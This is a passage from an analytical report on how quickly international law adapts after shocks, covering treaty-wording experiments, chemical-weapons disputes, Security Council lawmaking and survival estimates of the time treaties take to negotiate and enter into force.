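|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Familiar, with small improvements | Novel, on a path that never exactly repeats |
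| Treaty wording | Specific | Less precise: two general provisions and two vague ones |
| Client | An impartial registration office | The government that invented the satellite |

The specific text described orbits around a planet's centre of mass, while the general text referred only to a gravitational centre. The combined pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun held the new kind of satellite in its orbit, so it arguably met only the general definition.

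Canfil scored the answers on a seven-point scale that combined each participant's verdict with their confidence in it, with positive numbers meaning "restricted". When the wording was specific, participants readily judged the familiar satellite to be restricted (an estimate of 1.659) but not the novel one (−4.837). Both estimates were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The −4.837 is probably the interaction term in Canfil's regression, which measures how much the effect of specific wording changed when the satellite was novel. It cannot be an average answer, because a seven-point scale centred on zero stops at −3. If it is the interaction term, then compared with the less precise text, specific wording moved answers about 1.7 points towards restricting the familiar satellite and about 3.2 points away from restricting the novel one. With the less precise text, participants tended to restrict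 both satellites.

The answers of advisers working for the inventing government differed from those of impartial advisers by −0.272, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their arguments were different. Impartial advisers mostly relied on the plain meaning of the text, while government advisers put more weight on credibility and warned their client that other countries would not accept a strained reading.

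### What the trial can show about governments

The trial is good evidence that wording affects how lawyers read a rule. It is weaker evidence that vague wording divides them, because it did not test vague wording on its own. Canfil deliberately mixed vague provisions with general ones so that any agreement would arise despite the vague ones, which makes the effect of general terms more impressive.

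The contestants, unlike government lawyers, wrote for judges who would reward a clear and logical brief, which may have discouraged the far-fetched arguments that a defence ministry might welcome. They also knew exactly what the satellite could do, whereas states often hide new weapons from one another. Government lawyers only advise, and politicians can ignore them. Canfil accepts that a state may refuse to give up a very advantageous technology even if everyone agrees that a treaty covers it. The trial is therefore better evidence of the advice governments are likely to receive than of what they will do with it.

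### Tear gas in Vietnam

Canfil's historical evidence comes from two disputes over chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words, bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of anything analogous. In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new and much stronger tear gases in combat, then called "super tear gas". The protocol's drafters had barely considered tear gas, if at all, and police forces used the ordinary kind. The United States had signed but not ratified the protocol.

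Most governments read the ban broadly. On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that using any chemical agent in international armed conflict was illegal, according to the voting record of its *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969). Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against. An internal American review had concluded that August that the balance of opinion probably favoured the broad reading. This was awkward for President Nixon, who wanted to join the protocol to gain more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty.

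In Canfil's account, the United States eventually accepted the broad reading, but the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, an official history of the treaty, gives a different account. In December 1974 the Ford administration reaffirmed its view that the protocol did not cover tear gas, but offered to give up most first use as national policy. That satisfied the Senate, which had held up ratification over the issue since 1971. *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) kept several exceptions, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. Britain and Japan had also adopted readings in 1970 that did not rule out modern tear gas.

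So the protocol's general wording made the American position hard to maintain, and the United States gave up most uses of the weapon ten years after the news broke. But governments never fully agreed on what the words meant, and they had to settle the matter with a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, expressly forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare.

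### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as the opposite case. It runs to about 200 pages and includes lists of banned chemicals. Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret, was not on them. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one of these agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. According to Canfil, this omission kept the other parties from finding Russia in breach, so they had to amend the lists.

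This is a mistake about how the treaty works. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine what countries must declare and open to inspection. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that Britain needed no amendment to accuse Russia. It did so nine days after the attack at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. Russia rejected the accusation, and Britain did not invoke the convention's formal procedure for clarifying disputes. Canfil also writes that the Skripals died, but they survived. The only person killed was Dawn Sturgess, who sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

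The convention therefore had the kind of general ban that Canfil recommends, and that ban covered novichok from the start. Adding novichok to the lists took 27 months. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions in October 2018. Russia objected and made its own proposal. After Russia dropped one contested part, the members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and did not need ratification.

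Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the lists. This supports a narrower version of Canfil's argument, that lists are a poor way to enforce a general ban when a government is willing to develop agents that are not on them. Kelle also makes this argument.

### War crimes in civil wars

Courts and the Security Council have also attached new consequences to old rules. Common Article 3, a clause in all four Geneva Conventions, has banned murder and torture in civil wars since 1949. Until the 1990s, however, few lawyers thought that breaking it was an international crime.

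The genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994. On 8 November the Security Council created a tribunal solely to prosecute genocide and other serious violations connected with Rwanda that year, according to the United Nations (1996). Article 4 of its statute, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, covers violations of Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions. Rwanda, then a member of the Council, voted against the resolution, partly because the tribunal could not impose the death penalty.

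The judges of the separate Yugoslavia tribunal then had to decide whether the same principle was part of customary law. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was accused of murder and torture in Bosnian prison camps in 1992. His lawyers argued that the tribunal could try only war crimes committed in wars between states. The appeal judges rejected this argument on 2 October 1995 in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction*. They relied on military manuals, national laws, UN resolutions and earlier trials. They also reasoned that conduct too inhumane for wars between states could not be acceptable in a civil war.

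In July 1998, less than four years after the Rwanda statute, 120 states voted for the statute of the International Criminal Court, which includes war crimes in civil wars. However, the conduct had been unlawful for 45 years when the Rwanda statute was adopted, and murder and torture were already crimes in almost every country. The new part was individual responsibility under international law, which is a smaller change than writing an entirely new rule.

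### Resolution 1373

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously, in a meeting of about five minutes. It required states to criminalise the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' money, deny them refuge and report on their progress within 90 days. As with the Chernobyl conventions, much of the drafting had been done in advance. A 1999 treaty against terrorist financing contained many of the same duties, but it needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four. The Council made those duties binding on all 189 UN members at once. By autumn 2003, every member had submitted a first report.

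The resolution has no definition of terrorism, because states had never agreed on one. Governments could write their own, and human rights groups complained that some used the resolution to justify measures against political opponents. Canfil expects this kind of divergence from vague wording.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. In September 2001 none of the five permanent members had much reason to resist. The Council could not have imposed rules on Russia in the same way after the Salisbury attack, because Russia would have vetoed them.

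### "Instant" custom

Bin Cheng, a space lawyer at University College London, suggested in 1965 that customary law could also form almost immediately. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, satellites passed over other countries without permission, and no government protested. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously declared that every state was free to explore space and that none could claim it as territory.

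UN General Assembly declarations are not binding in themselves. But Cheng argued that the essential element of customary law is states' shared belief that a rule is law, and that state practice is only evidence of this belief. If a vote can prove the belief, the rule can exist without years of practice.

Critics answered that custom without practice is a contradiction in terms. Votes are also unreliable evidence, since governments often support a declaration because it does not bind them. In 1969 the International Court of Justice took a middle position, holding that a new custom can form in a short period, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states most affected. The International Law Commission rejected instant custom in 2018.

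Outer space was an unusually easy case, since the only two countries that could launch satellites both supported the 1963 principles. Even so, states relied on custom only briefly before writing the principles into the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967. Tear gas was a harder case. In 1969 eighty governments voted to declare what the law was, but the state using the gas disagreed, and Britain's disarmament minister argued that only the parties to the protocol could interpret it.

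### Is it legitimate to change law without consent?

These shortcuts can bind states that never agreed to the result. Critics of Resolution 1373 said that fifteen governments, five of them with a veto, should not write general laws for everyone else, because they believed the Charter gave the Council emergency powers to deal with particular threats. India objected similarly in 2004, when the Council used the same method to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Judges face the same complaint. In the Tadić case, Judge Li wrote separately that the majority had assumed a power to legislate nobody had given the tribunal. Krisch recalls that Georg Schwarzenberger, a leading scholar of legal change, attacked the International Court of Justice in 1976 for interpreting the UN Charter ever more loosely.

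Defenders reply that states already consented when they joined the UN and accepted the Council's powers, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted future adjustments. Hersch Lauterpacht argued in 1933 that a court cannot refuse to decide a case, and that adapting old rules is part of a judge's work when there is no legislature to do it. Requiring fresh consent each time would also let a government that profits from a gap in the law keep it open.

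This reply works better for the Montreal Protocol than for Resolution 1373. Governments that joined the protocol knew which chemicals the others could restrict, and they could leave, whereas those that joined the UN in 1945 could hardly have expected orders about their banking laws. Lauterpacht himself thought international law could manage without a legislature only while it dealt with relations between states, not their internal affairs. The Council also depends on national parliaments, police and banks to carry out its orders, so a government that resents a rule can still apply it badly.

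### Dates for changes without a new treaty

For war crimes in civil wars, the law's response time is counted from the Rwandan genocide. An earlier start is also defensible, because reporters had revealed the Bosnian camps in August 1992.

| Change | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol and tear gas | Mar 1965 | None needed | 16 Dec 1969 (Assembly vote) | Non-binding | 8 Apr 1975 (US renounces most first use) |
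| Novichok added to the lists | 4 Mar 2018 | None needed | 27 Nov 2019 | 7 Jun 2020 | From Jun 2020 |
| War crimes in civil wars | Apr 1994 | None needed | 8 Nov 1994 (Rwanda statute); 2 Oct 1995 (Tadić) | No fixed date for custom | May 1997 (Tadić convicted) |
| Resolution 1373 | 11 Sep 2001 | None needed | 28 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 2003 (all members had reported) |
| Freedom of outer space | 4 Oct 1957 | Dec 1961 | 13 Dec 1963 (declaration) | 10 Oct 1967 (treaty) | From 1957 in practice |

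## How long adaptation takes

Most studies of how long treaties take begin measuring only after governments have agreed to negotiate, or after they have signed. They give good figures for negotiation and ratification but almost none for the wait between a shock and a mandate to negotiate. Estimating that wait requires examining individual cases, including those still without a mandate.

### Published samples

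The clearest figures on negotiation time come from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, used news reports to find when governments announced talks on each of 88 regional trade agreements and when they reached a deal. For agreements between 1988 and 2009, the average gap was 28 months. The list contains only signed agreements, so the average leaves out failed negotiations and is too low an estimate for talks that have just begun. Global trade rounds have grown much longer. The first, in 1947, took six months, and the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, took 91. The Doha Round began in November 2001, and governments have never concluded it.

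Ratifying a treaty can take as long as negotiating it. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) uses data on more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. In about half of cases, both governments ratified within two years of signing, but at the end of 2005 a quarter of all signed treaties were still not in force. Some of those were new, but others had stalled. Brazil signed fourteen in the mid and late 1990s and ratified none, while all fifteen of Japan's treaties were in force.

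In a table of multilateral treaties compiled by KEI, an advocacy group that works on intellectual property, the median time from agreement to entry into force was 3.6 years for 29 intellectual property treaties and 1.9 years for 21 treaties on other subjects. The number of ratifications required can't explain the difference, since the typical intellectual property treaty needed five and the typical other treaty needed twenty.

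These medians cover only 24 and 19 treaties, because the table gives no duration for the rest. Three of the intellectual property treaties had not entered into force when KEI compiled the table, and two still haven't. Counting all three as slower than the median raises that median from 3.6 to 4.2 years. The table dates the start of the Mine Ban Treaty to 2009 instead of 1999, but correcting this lowers the other median by less than a month.

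Another measure of ratification is the probability that a state that has not yet ratified a treaty will do so in a given year. For 255 environmental treaties that opened between 1950 and 2000, this probability was about 2 per cent in each of the first four years and about 1 per cent in each of the next twelve. At those rates, a state has roughly an 18 per cent chance of ratifying a given treaty within sixteen years. On average, three states had ratified after one year, eight after two and seventeen after five.

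The mercury convention and the biosafety protocol each needed fifty ratifications, and the Pandemic Agreement needs sixty, so treaties like these must far exceed this average to take effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because more than half of the 255 treaties are regional and distant countries had little reason to join them. By the end of the period, France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the treaties, the United States 74, China 50 and India 49.

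### Fewer new treaties

All these samples rely heavily on treaties from the twentieth century, when states concluded more of them. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) count between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s. They count only 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none for 2011, 2012 and 2013. The zero for 2013 cannot cover the whole year, since states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April and the mercury convention in October, but the decline is clear. The number of treaties that American presidents sent to the Senate also fell, from 210 in the 1990s to 136 in the 2000s.

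If protocols, amendments and annexes are included, the total fell from 109 in the 1990s to 77 in the 2000s, a drop of 29 per cent instead of 46 per cent. This broader count is probably the better measure of legal adaptation, because the main ozone and biosafety rules were both adopted as protocols.

How the decline affects a forecast depends on its cause. Pauwelyn and his colleagues think governments have partly run out of subjects that need a treaty and partly come to prefer informal arrangements, such as the Financial Stability Board. If so, states that really want a treaty may get one as quickly as before. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, finds some evidence that existing treaties already cover many subjects, but argues that states still regularly ask for new ones. He thinks the main obstacle is that the great powers can no longer agree on binding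 rules. If he is right, the same shock would take longer to produce a treaty now than in 1985.

Kravik, a lawyer at Norway's foreign ministry, made an exception for the law of the sea, and later events support him. States adopted a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. States can still finish texts on other subjects, such as the UN Convention against Cybercrime and the Pandemic Agreement, but neither of these is in force.

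As a rough calculation, suppose that a problem's yearly chance of producing a treaty does not depend on how long it has waited, and that this chance has fallen in proportion to the number of new treaties, from about 36 a decade to 20. Waits would then be about 1.8 times as long, so a median of ten years would become eighteen. This assumption is pessimistic because it attributes the whole decline to slower treaty-making and none of it to lower demand.

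Differences in how fast states ratify treaties can also disappear. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) tracks the ratification of 350 treaties since 1945. States with left-wing leaders ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders during the Cold War, but the difference has been negligible since. An estimate that pooled the two periods would overstate the difference today.

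### The cases side by side

The table below shows the dates of the binding cases as intervals in years. A plus sign marks an unfinished case, measured up to 5 December 2026, and a dash marks an interval that does not apply or has no usable start date. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Binding result | Shock to mandate | Mandate to text | Shock to text | Text to entry into force |
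|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Assistance convention | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | 6.9 | 3.8 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | 10.7 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| Amended health regulations | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.5+ |
| Partial test ban | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
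| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20.3 | 2.6 | 22.9 | 1.7 |
| Outer Space Treaty | – | – | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Cartagena Protocol | 1.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Liability supplement to Cartagena | 9.8 | 6.6 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| Verification of the biological weapons ban | About 2 | Failed after 7 | 34+ | – |
| Treaty on state conduct in cyberspace | 19.6+ | – | 19.6+ | – |
| Budapest Convention | – | 4.8 | – | 2.6 |
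| UN Convention against Cybercrime | – | 4.6 | – | 2.3+ |
| Replacement of NAFTA's investment chapter | 16.7 | 1.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Australia–Hong Kong agreement | 5.5 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| EU agreement ending internal investment treaties | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Permanent investment tribunals | 16.9 | 9.4+ | 26.3+ | – |
| Energy Charter reform | 9.7 | 6.0 | 15.7 | 2.0+ |
| EU agreement on interpreting the Energy Charter Treaty | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
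| Minamata Convention (from 1956) | 52.8 | 3.9 | 56.7 | 4.6 |
| *Without a new treaty:* | | | | |
| NAFTA interpretation | – | – | 0.9 | 0 |
| Novichok added to the lists | – | – | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Rwanda tribunal statute | – | – | 0.6 | 0 |
| Resolution 1373 | – | – | Under 0.1 | 0 |

For non-binding results, the last column counts from adoption until the main states began applying the rules.

| Non-binding result | Shock to mandate | Mandate to text | Shock to text | Text to implementation |
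|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat on bank supervision | 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 1.5 | Gradual |
| Basel I | – | – | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Basel III, 2010 package | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 (EU and US) |
| Basel III, 2017 revision | About 3 | More than 6 | 9.2 | 7.1 (EU, most rules); 9.0+ (US) |
| FATF crypto rules | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 (UK); incomplete elsewhere |
| Basel crypto standard | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0+ |
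| Eleven cyber norms | 6.7 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 11.4+ |
| UNCITRAL procedural texts | 16.9 | 6.0 | 22.9 | 3.4+ |
| UN declaration on tear gas | – | – | 4.7 | 5.3 (US) |
| UN principles on outer space | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | Already in practice |

The two tables leave out withdrawals from the Energy Charter Treaty because they need no negotiation, the creation of the Financial Stability Board because the Board is an institution, and India's model treaty because it is one government's starting position for negotiations.

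Negotiation times vary much less than the waits before them. The time from shock to mandate ranges from 25 days to almost 53 years. Governments had a formal mandate in 21 of the binding rows, and the median negotiation took 3.5 years, counting the two without a result as longer than the median. The median time from text to entry into force was 1.8 years, very close to KEI's figure for treaties outside intellectual property.

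The median non-binding text came 5.8 years after its shock. This figure makes soft law look faster than it is, because all ten cases ended in a text and failed attempts at a standard would be hard to find. Several of these standards then took as long to apply as they had taken to write.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The binding rows are not independent, because some come from the same shock. For example, three come from Chernobyl, and two each come from Covid-19 and the 1974 ozone warning. Averaging over rows would therefore count some shocks more than once.

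A fairer calculation measures how long each problem went without a main binding text. This is possible for seven cases: nuclear accidents, pandemics, biosafety, the ozone layer, the Energy Charter Treaty, nuclear weapons and state conduct in cyberspace.

The cyber case still has no text after 19.6 years. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to include such unfinished cases in 1958, originally for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. Their formula is

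S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n)

S(t) is the estimated share of cases still waiting after t years. At each time when a case ends, n is the number of cases still waiting just before, and d is the number that end at that time. The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for every such time up to t. An unfinished case counts in n until its observation period ends, then drops out without lowering S.

| Years since shock | Event | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
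|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Chernobyl: notification convention | 7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 5.3 | Covid-19: Pandemic Agreement | 6 | 5/6 | 0.71 |
| 5.7 | Biosafety: Cartagena Protocol | 5 | 4/5 | 0.57 |
| 13.2 | Ozone: Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| 15.7 | Energy Charter reform | 3 | 2/3 | 0.29 |
| 19.6 | Cyberspace: unfinished, drops out | 2 | – | 0.29 |
| 22.9 | Nuclear weapons: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

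The median, the time at which S first falls to one half or below, is 13.2 years. Without the cyber case it would be about 9.5 years. S is zero in the last row only because the longest wait in the sample happened to end, not because every shock produces a treaty within 23 years.

Most of the 13.2 years passed before negotiations began. The median time from shock to mandate, calculated the same way, was 9.7 years, or 6.9 if the ozone case is measured to the 1981 mandate for the framework convention. The six negotiations that followed took a median of about three years.

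The estimate is very unstable for entry into force. Four of the seven problems have a treaty in force, after 0.5, 9.3, 14.5 and 24.6 years, and the other three do not yet have one. The estimated share of problems without a treaty in force (S) is still 0.51 after 14.5 years, so the median jumps to 24.6 years, the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took. Counting the Energy Charter reform from its provisional application would lower the median to 16.4 years.

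### How far the median moves

Changing a single judgment about a single case can more than halve the estimate for an agreed text:

| Change | Median, years |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 |
| Ozone clock starts with the Antarctic report of 1985 | 5.7 |
| Nuclear case measured from the 1954 fallout to the test ban | 9.4 |
| Biosafety clock starts with recombinant DNA in 1973 | 15.7 |
| Pandemic Agreement counts as unfinished until it has its annex | 15.7 |
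| Mercury (from 2003) and biological weapons verification added | 13.2 |

Changing the ozone start date has the largest effect because it moves a case from the middle of the list to near the start. Measuring from 1985 is useful for judging how fast states act once they have strong evidence of harm, but less useful to someone who has only a scientist's warning, as observers did in 1974.

Measured adaptation time also depends on which legal response analysts choose as the endpoint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, dates the large-scale use of chemical weapons to 1915, the ban on their use to 1925 and comprehensive control to 1993. Adaptation therefore took ten years if measured to the ban, or 78 if measured to comprehensive control. Of the seven texts above, the notification convention, like the 1925 ban, dealt with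 only part of the problem. Replacing it with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took 8.1 years, happens to leave the median at 13.2 years.

Seven cases are too few to give a precise figure, even if every date were undisputed. A standard 95 per cent interval for the median runs from about 5 to 23 years. That interval assumes a random sample of shocks, but these seven are hand-picked, prominent cases.

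Shocks that never led to talks could change the result more than any disputed date. Adding two old shocks that still have no treaty after more than 23 years would raise the median from 13.2 years to 15.7, and adding four would raise it to 22.9. With six, the median could not be calculated, because more than half of all cases would still be without a treaty at the end of the longest observed wait. Nobody knows how many such shocks there are, but six does not seem a large number for eighty years of accidents, crises and inventions. The 13.2 years are best read as the typical wait for a problem that governments considered important enough to discuss.

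### Whether the treaties work

A treaty can enter into force quickly and change very little. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*PNAS*, 2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones, which covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction.

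The researchers also compared how treaties hold their members to account. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years to agree, and its members review one another's reports without penalties, which is a weak method if these findings are right.

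The finding is weaker than the title suggests. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how large it is. Such studies also need non-members to compare with members. That comparison is difficult for the Montreal Protocol because almost every state has joined, yet its members plainly did stop making CFCs. The good record of trade and finance treaties does not automatically extend to the Basel standards, which are not treaties.

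Studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, the date of the agreed text matters more than the date of entry into force, and long waits for ratification do less harm than they appear to. But governments may also sign treaties because they have already begun to change their policies, in which case the improvement would appear around signature even if the treaty had caused none of it.

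## What speeds adaptation and what slows it

For the seven problems in the survival estimate, it took a median of 9.7 years to get a negotiating mandate and then about three years to produce a text. Most proposals for faster treaties are meant to shorten the negotiation or the ratification that follows. A tight deadline or a better voting rule might save a year or two, but neither helps when governments have not agreed to negotiate.

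### Sudden shifts or many routes

In *The Dynamics of International Law* (2010), Paul Diehl and Charlotte Ku argue that international law stays stable for long periods and then shifts suddenly. They distinguish an "operating system", the rules on how states make and enforce law, from a "normative system", the rules on how states should behave. When the two no longer match, as when states have outlawed an act but have no court to try offenders, tension builds until events outside the law force a change.

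In *The Many Paths of Change in International Law*, Krisch and Yildiz (2023) object that this theory concentrates on new treaties and uses cases to illustrate its claims, not to test them. They think change also comes through what states do, votes in international organisations, officials and expert bodies, courts, and private authorities such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Judges and experts can't openly claim to be changing the law, so they usually change it in small steps.

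Krisch and Yildiz suggest four conditions that make a change more likely to succeed:

- State positions: more support helps, especially from the states most active in the field.
- The existing rule: people can more easily shift a rule that is already in dispute, or present the change as an extension of something they accept. A change that permits more conduct also needs less support than one that forbids it.
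- Institutions: a court or expert body that people in the field respect can take up the proposal.
- Openings: a war, an atrocity or a new idea can make the old rule look indefensible.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, so a respected court may manage with little support from governments. These are conjectures, but the point about permissive rules fits two cases from the early Cold War. Governments quickly accepted satellites passing over their territory, which left each of them free to launch its own, but they never agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

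The two theories conflict less than they appear to, because Krisch and Yildiz accept that long periods of calm broken by sudden change may describe treaty-making well. But even for treaties, a shock is a poor predictor of rapid change. Chernobyl led to two conventions in five months, while WannaCry and NotPetya did not restart the UN talks on cyberattacks.

### What 25 case studies found

Krisch and Yildiz's project examined 25 attempts, some of them unsuccessful, to change international law over four decades. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, a summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, reports that the available routes strongly affected how quickly and easily change happened. Opposition made change harder, but even large numbers of states often could not prevent it. Krisch, Yildiz and Martínez Esponda (2026), in *Change in international law paths, processes, power*, conclude that success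 depended less on support from many states or from the major powers than on backing from authorities and institutions in the field. They still doubt that international law changes fast enough for today's world.

Krisch gives the example of the right to water, which no general human rights treaty mentioned. In 2001 the UN committee of experts that monitors the treaty on economic and social rights decided to write an interpretation, which it adopted in 2002. The United States still denied in 2007 that the right existed. The General Assembly recognised it in 2010 with 41 abstentions and reaffirmed it in 2015 without a vote. The experts took about a year, and governments took another thirteen to stop disputing that the right existed.

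Courts can adapt the law faster, but they can do so over a powerful state's objection only while that state tolerates the court. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges narrowed the test for when a state-owned company counts as a "public body", which decides whether its cheap loans or supplies can be subsidies. China wanted this change, while the United States, the EU, Canada and Mexico had argued against it. Later panels followed the ruling. But it added to American frustration with the judges, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeal body stopped working in December 2019.

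These findings don't carry over directly to treaties, because the project counts as change any shift in the legal arguments people accept, which is a much lower bar than agreeing on a text that binds its parties.

### Which treaties get updated

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tracked 371 environmental treaties that states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, parties had added a protocol or amendment to 141 of them, or 38 per cent. The researchers used survival analysis for repeated events, which counts every change to a treaty and treats a treaty with no changes as an unfinished case.

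One explanation is that governments revise a treaty when they learn something they did not know during the negotiations. They learn that signatories are unhappy when few of them ratify, and low ratification was the strongest predictor of revision. In the model, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of signatories that have not ratified raises the rate of revision by roughly 40 per cent. China and India, for example, initially refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no money. The parties created a fund in 1990, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

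New members also bring change. The states that founded the whaling convention in 1946 wanted to manage whale stocks for hunting. By 1982 the convention had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they set the commercial catch limit at zero.

Treaty design mattered too. Treaties with amendment procedures were amended about five times as often as those without. Treaties whose parties met regularly had about 3.4 times the rate of protocols and 4.6 times the rate of amendments. This association was not significant when the researchers pooled protocols and amendments, which they attributed to outliers such as MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL had the most revisions, but its text sets up no such regular meeting. In practice, a committee of the UN's shipping agency adopts its amendments, so it is hardly a counterexample. Formal channels for scientists and campaigners made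 no detectable difference.

Drafters who expect to revise a treaty are more likely to provide for meetings, so the meetings may not cause all the revisions. Laurens and colleagues also take their results as evidence that small revisions do not need dramatic outside events. That seems right, but their model has no variable for accidents or disasters, so it can't show that such events don't matter.

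### What lengthens a negotiation

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, measured 198 trade negotiations since 1990 from start to signature and found a median of about 21 months. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years. The 14-year figure probably includes early discussions from 2000, as the two governments did not open formal talks until 2009.

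Earlier researchers had linked longer talks to larger groups, deeper commitments and doubts about whether a partner would carry out the deal. In Lechner and Wüthrich's model, each extra member lengthens talks by about 2 per cent, so ten more members would extend a 21-month negotiation to about 26 months. This modest effect fits the experience of the Basel Committee, which agreed its 2010 package faster after doubling in size.

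Among democracies, talks took longer the further an agreement went beyond what the partners had accepted in earlier deals. Autocracies showed no such pattern. Democratic governments found services, investment and intellectual property especially difficult to negotiate, probably because voters and companies at home can punish them for a bad deal.

The evidence on how flexibility affects the length of talks is divided. Lechner and Wüthrich found that clauses letting a government restore trade barriers in an emergency were associated with shorter talks, while strict conditions on using those clauses were associated with longer ones. Some researchers expect escape clauses to lengthen talks, because a flexible agreement should last longer and so gives governments more reason to bargain hard over it. Like Moser and Rose, Lechner and Wüthrich studied only signed agreements, so they could not identify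 the features that make talks collapse.

### Eight accelerators on matched cases

The cases in earlier sections allow a rougher test. Each row below pairs two cases that are alike in subject, forum or period but differ in the feature that is supposed to speed adaptation.

| Accelerator | With it | Without it | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ready before the shock | Early notification convention: 4 months from mandate to text | Convention on Nuclear Safety: 2.7 years | Safety rules affect how a country runs its reactors |
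| Standing institution | Novichok added to the lists: 21 months from the attack | Tear gas under the Geneva Protocol: 10 years to a partial settlement | Novichok was already illegal |
| No indispensable state | Cartagena Protocol: 4.2 years | Biological weapons protocol: failed after 7 | Importers can check seed at their own border |
| Opt-out or automatic amendments | Copenhagen ozone adjustments: in force after 10 months, for all parties | Copenhagen ozone amendment: 19 months, for those that ratified | The amendment added new chemicals |
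| Low entry-into-force threshold | Liability supplement (40 ratifications): 7.4 years | Cartagena Protocol (50 ratifications): 3.6 years | Little demand for liability rules |
| Provisional application | Energy Charter reform: 9 months | Energy Charter trade amendment of 1998: almost 12 years | Several states opted out of the reform |
| Deadline | Basel III, 2010 package: 15 months | Basel III, 2017 revision: more than 6 years | The crisis was fresh in 2010 |
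| Majority voting | Cluster munitions convention: 15 months | Consensus talks on the same weapons: failed after 4 years | Different participants |

The two ozone decisions give the cleanest comparison because the same governments made both at the same meeting. They are strong evidence that automatic amendments speed adaptation, although these work only when states have accepted the procedure in advance.

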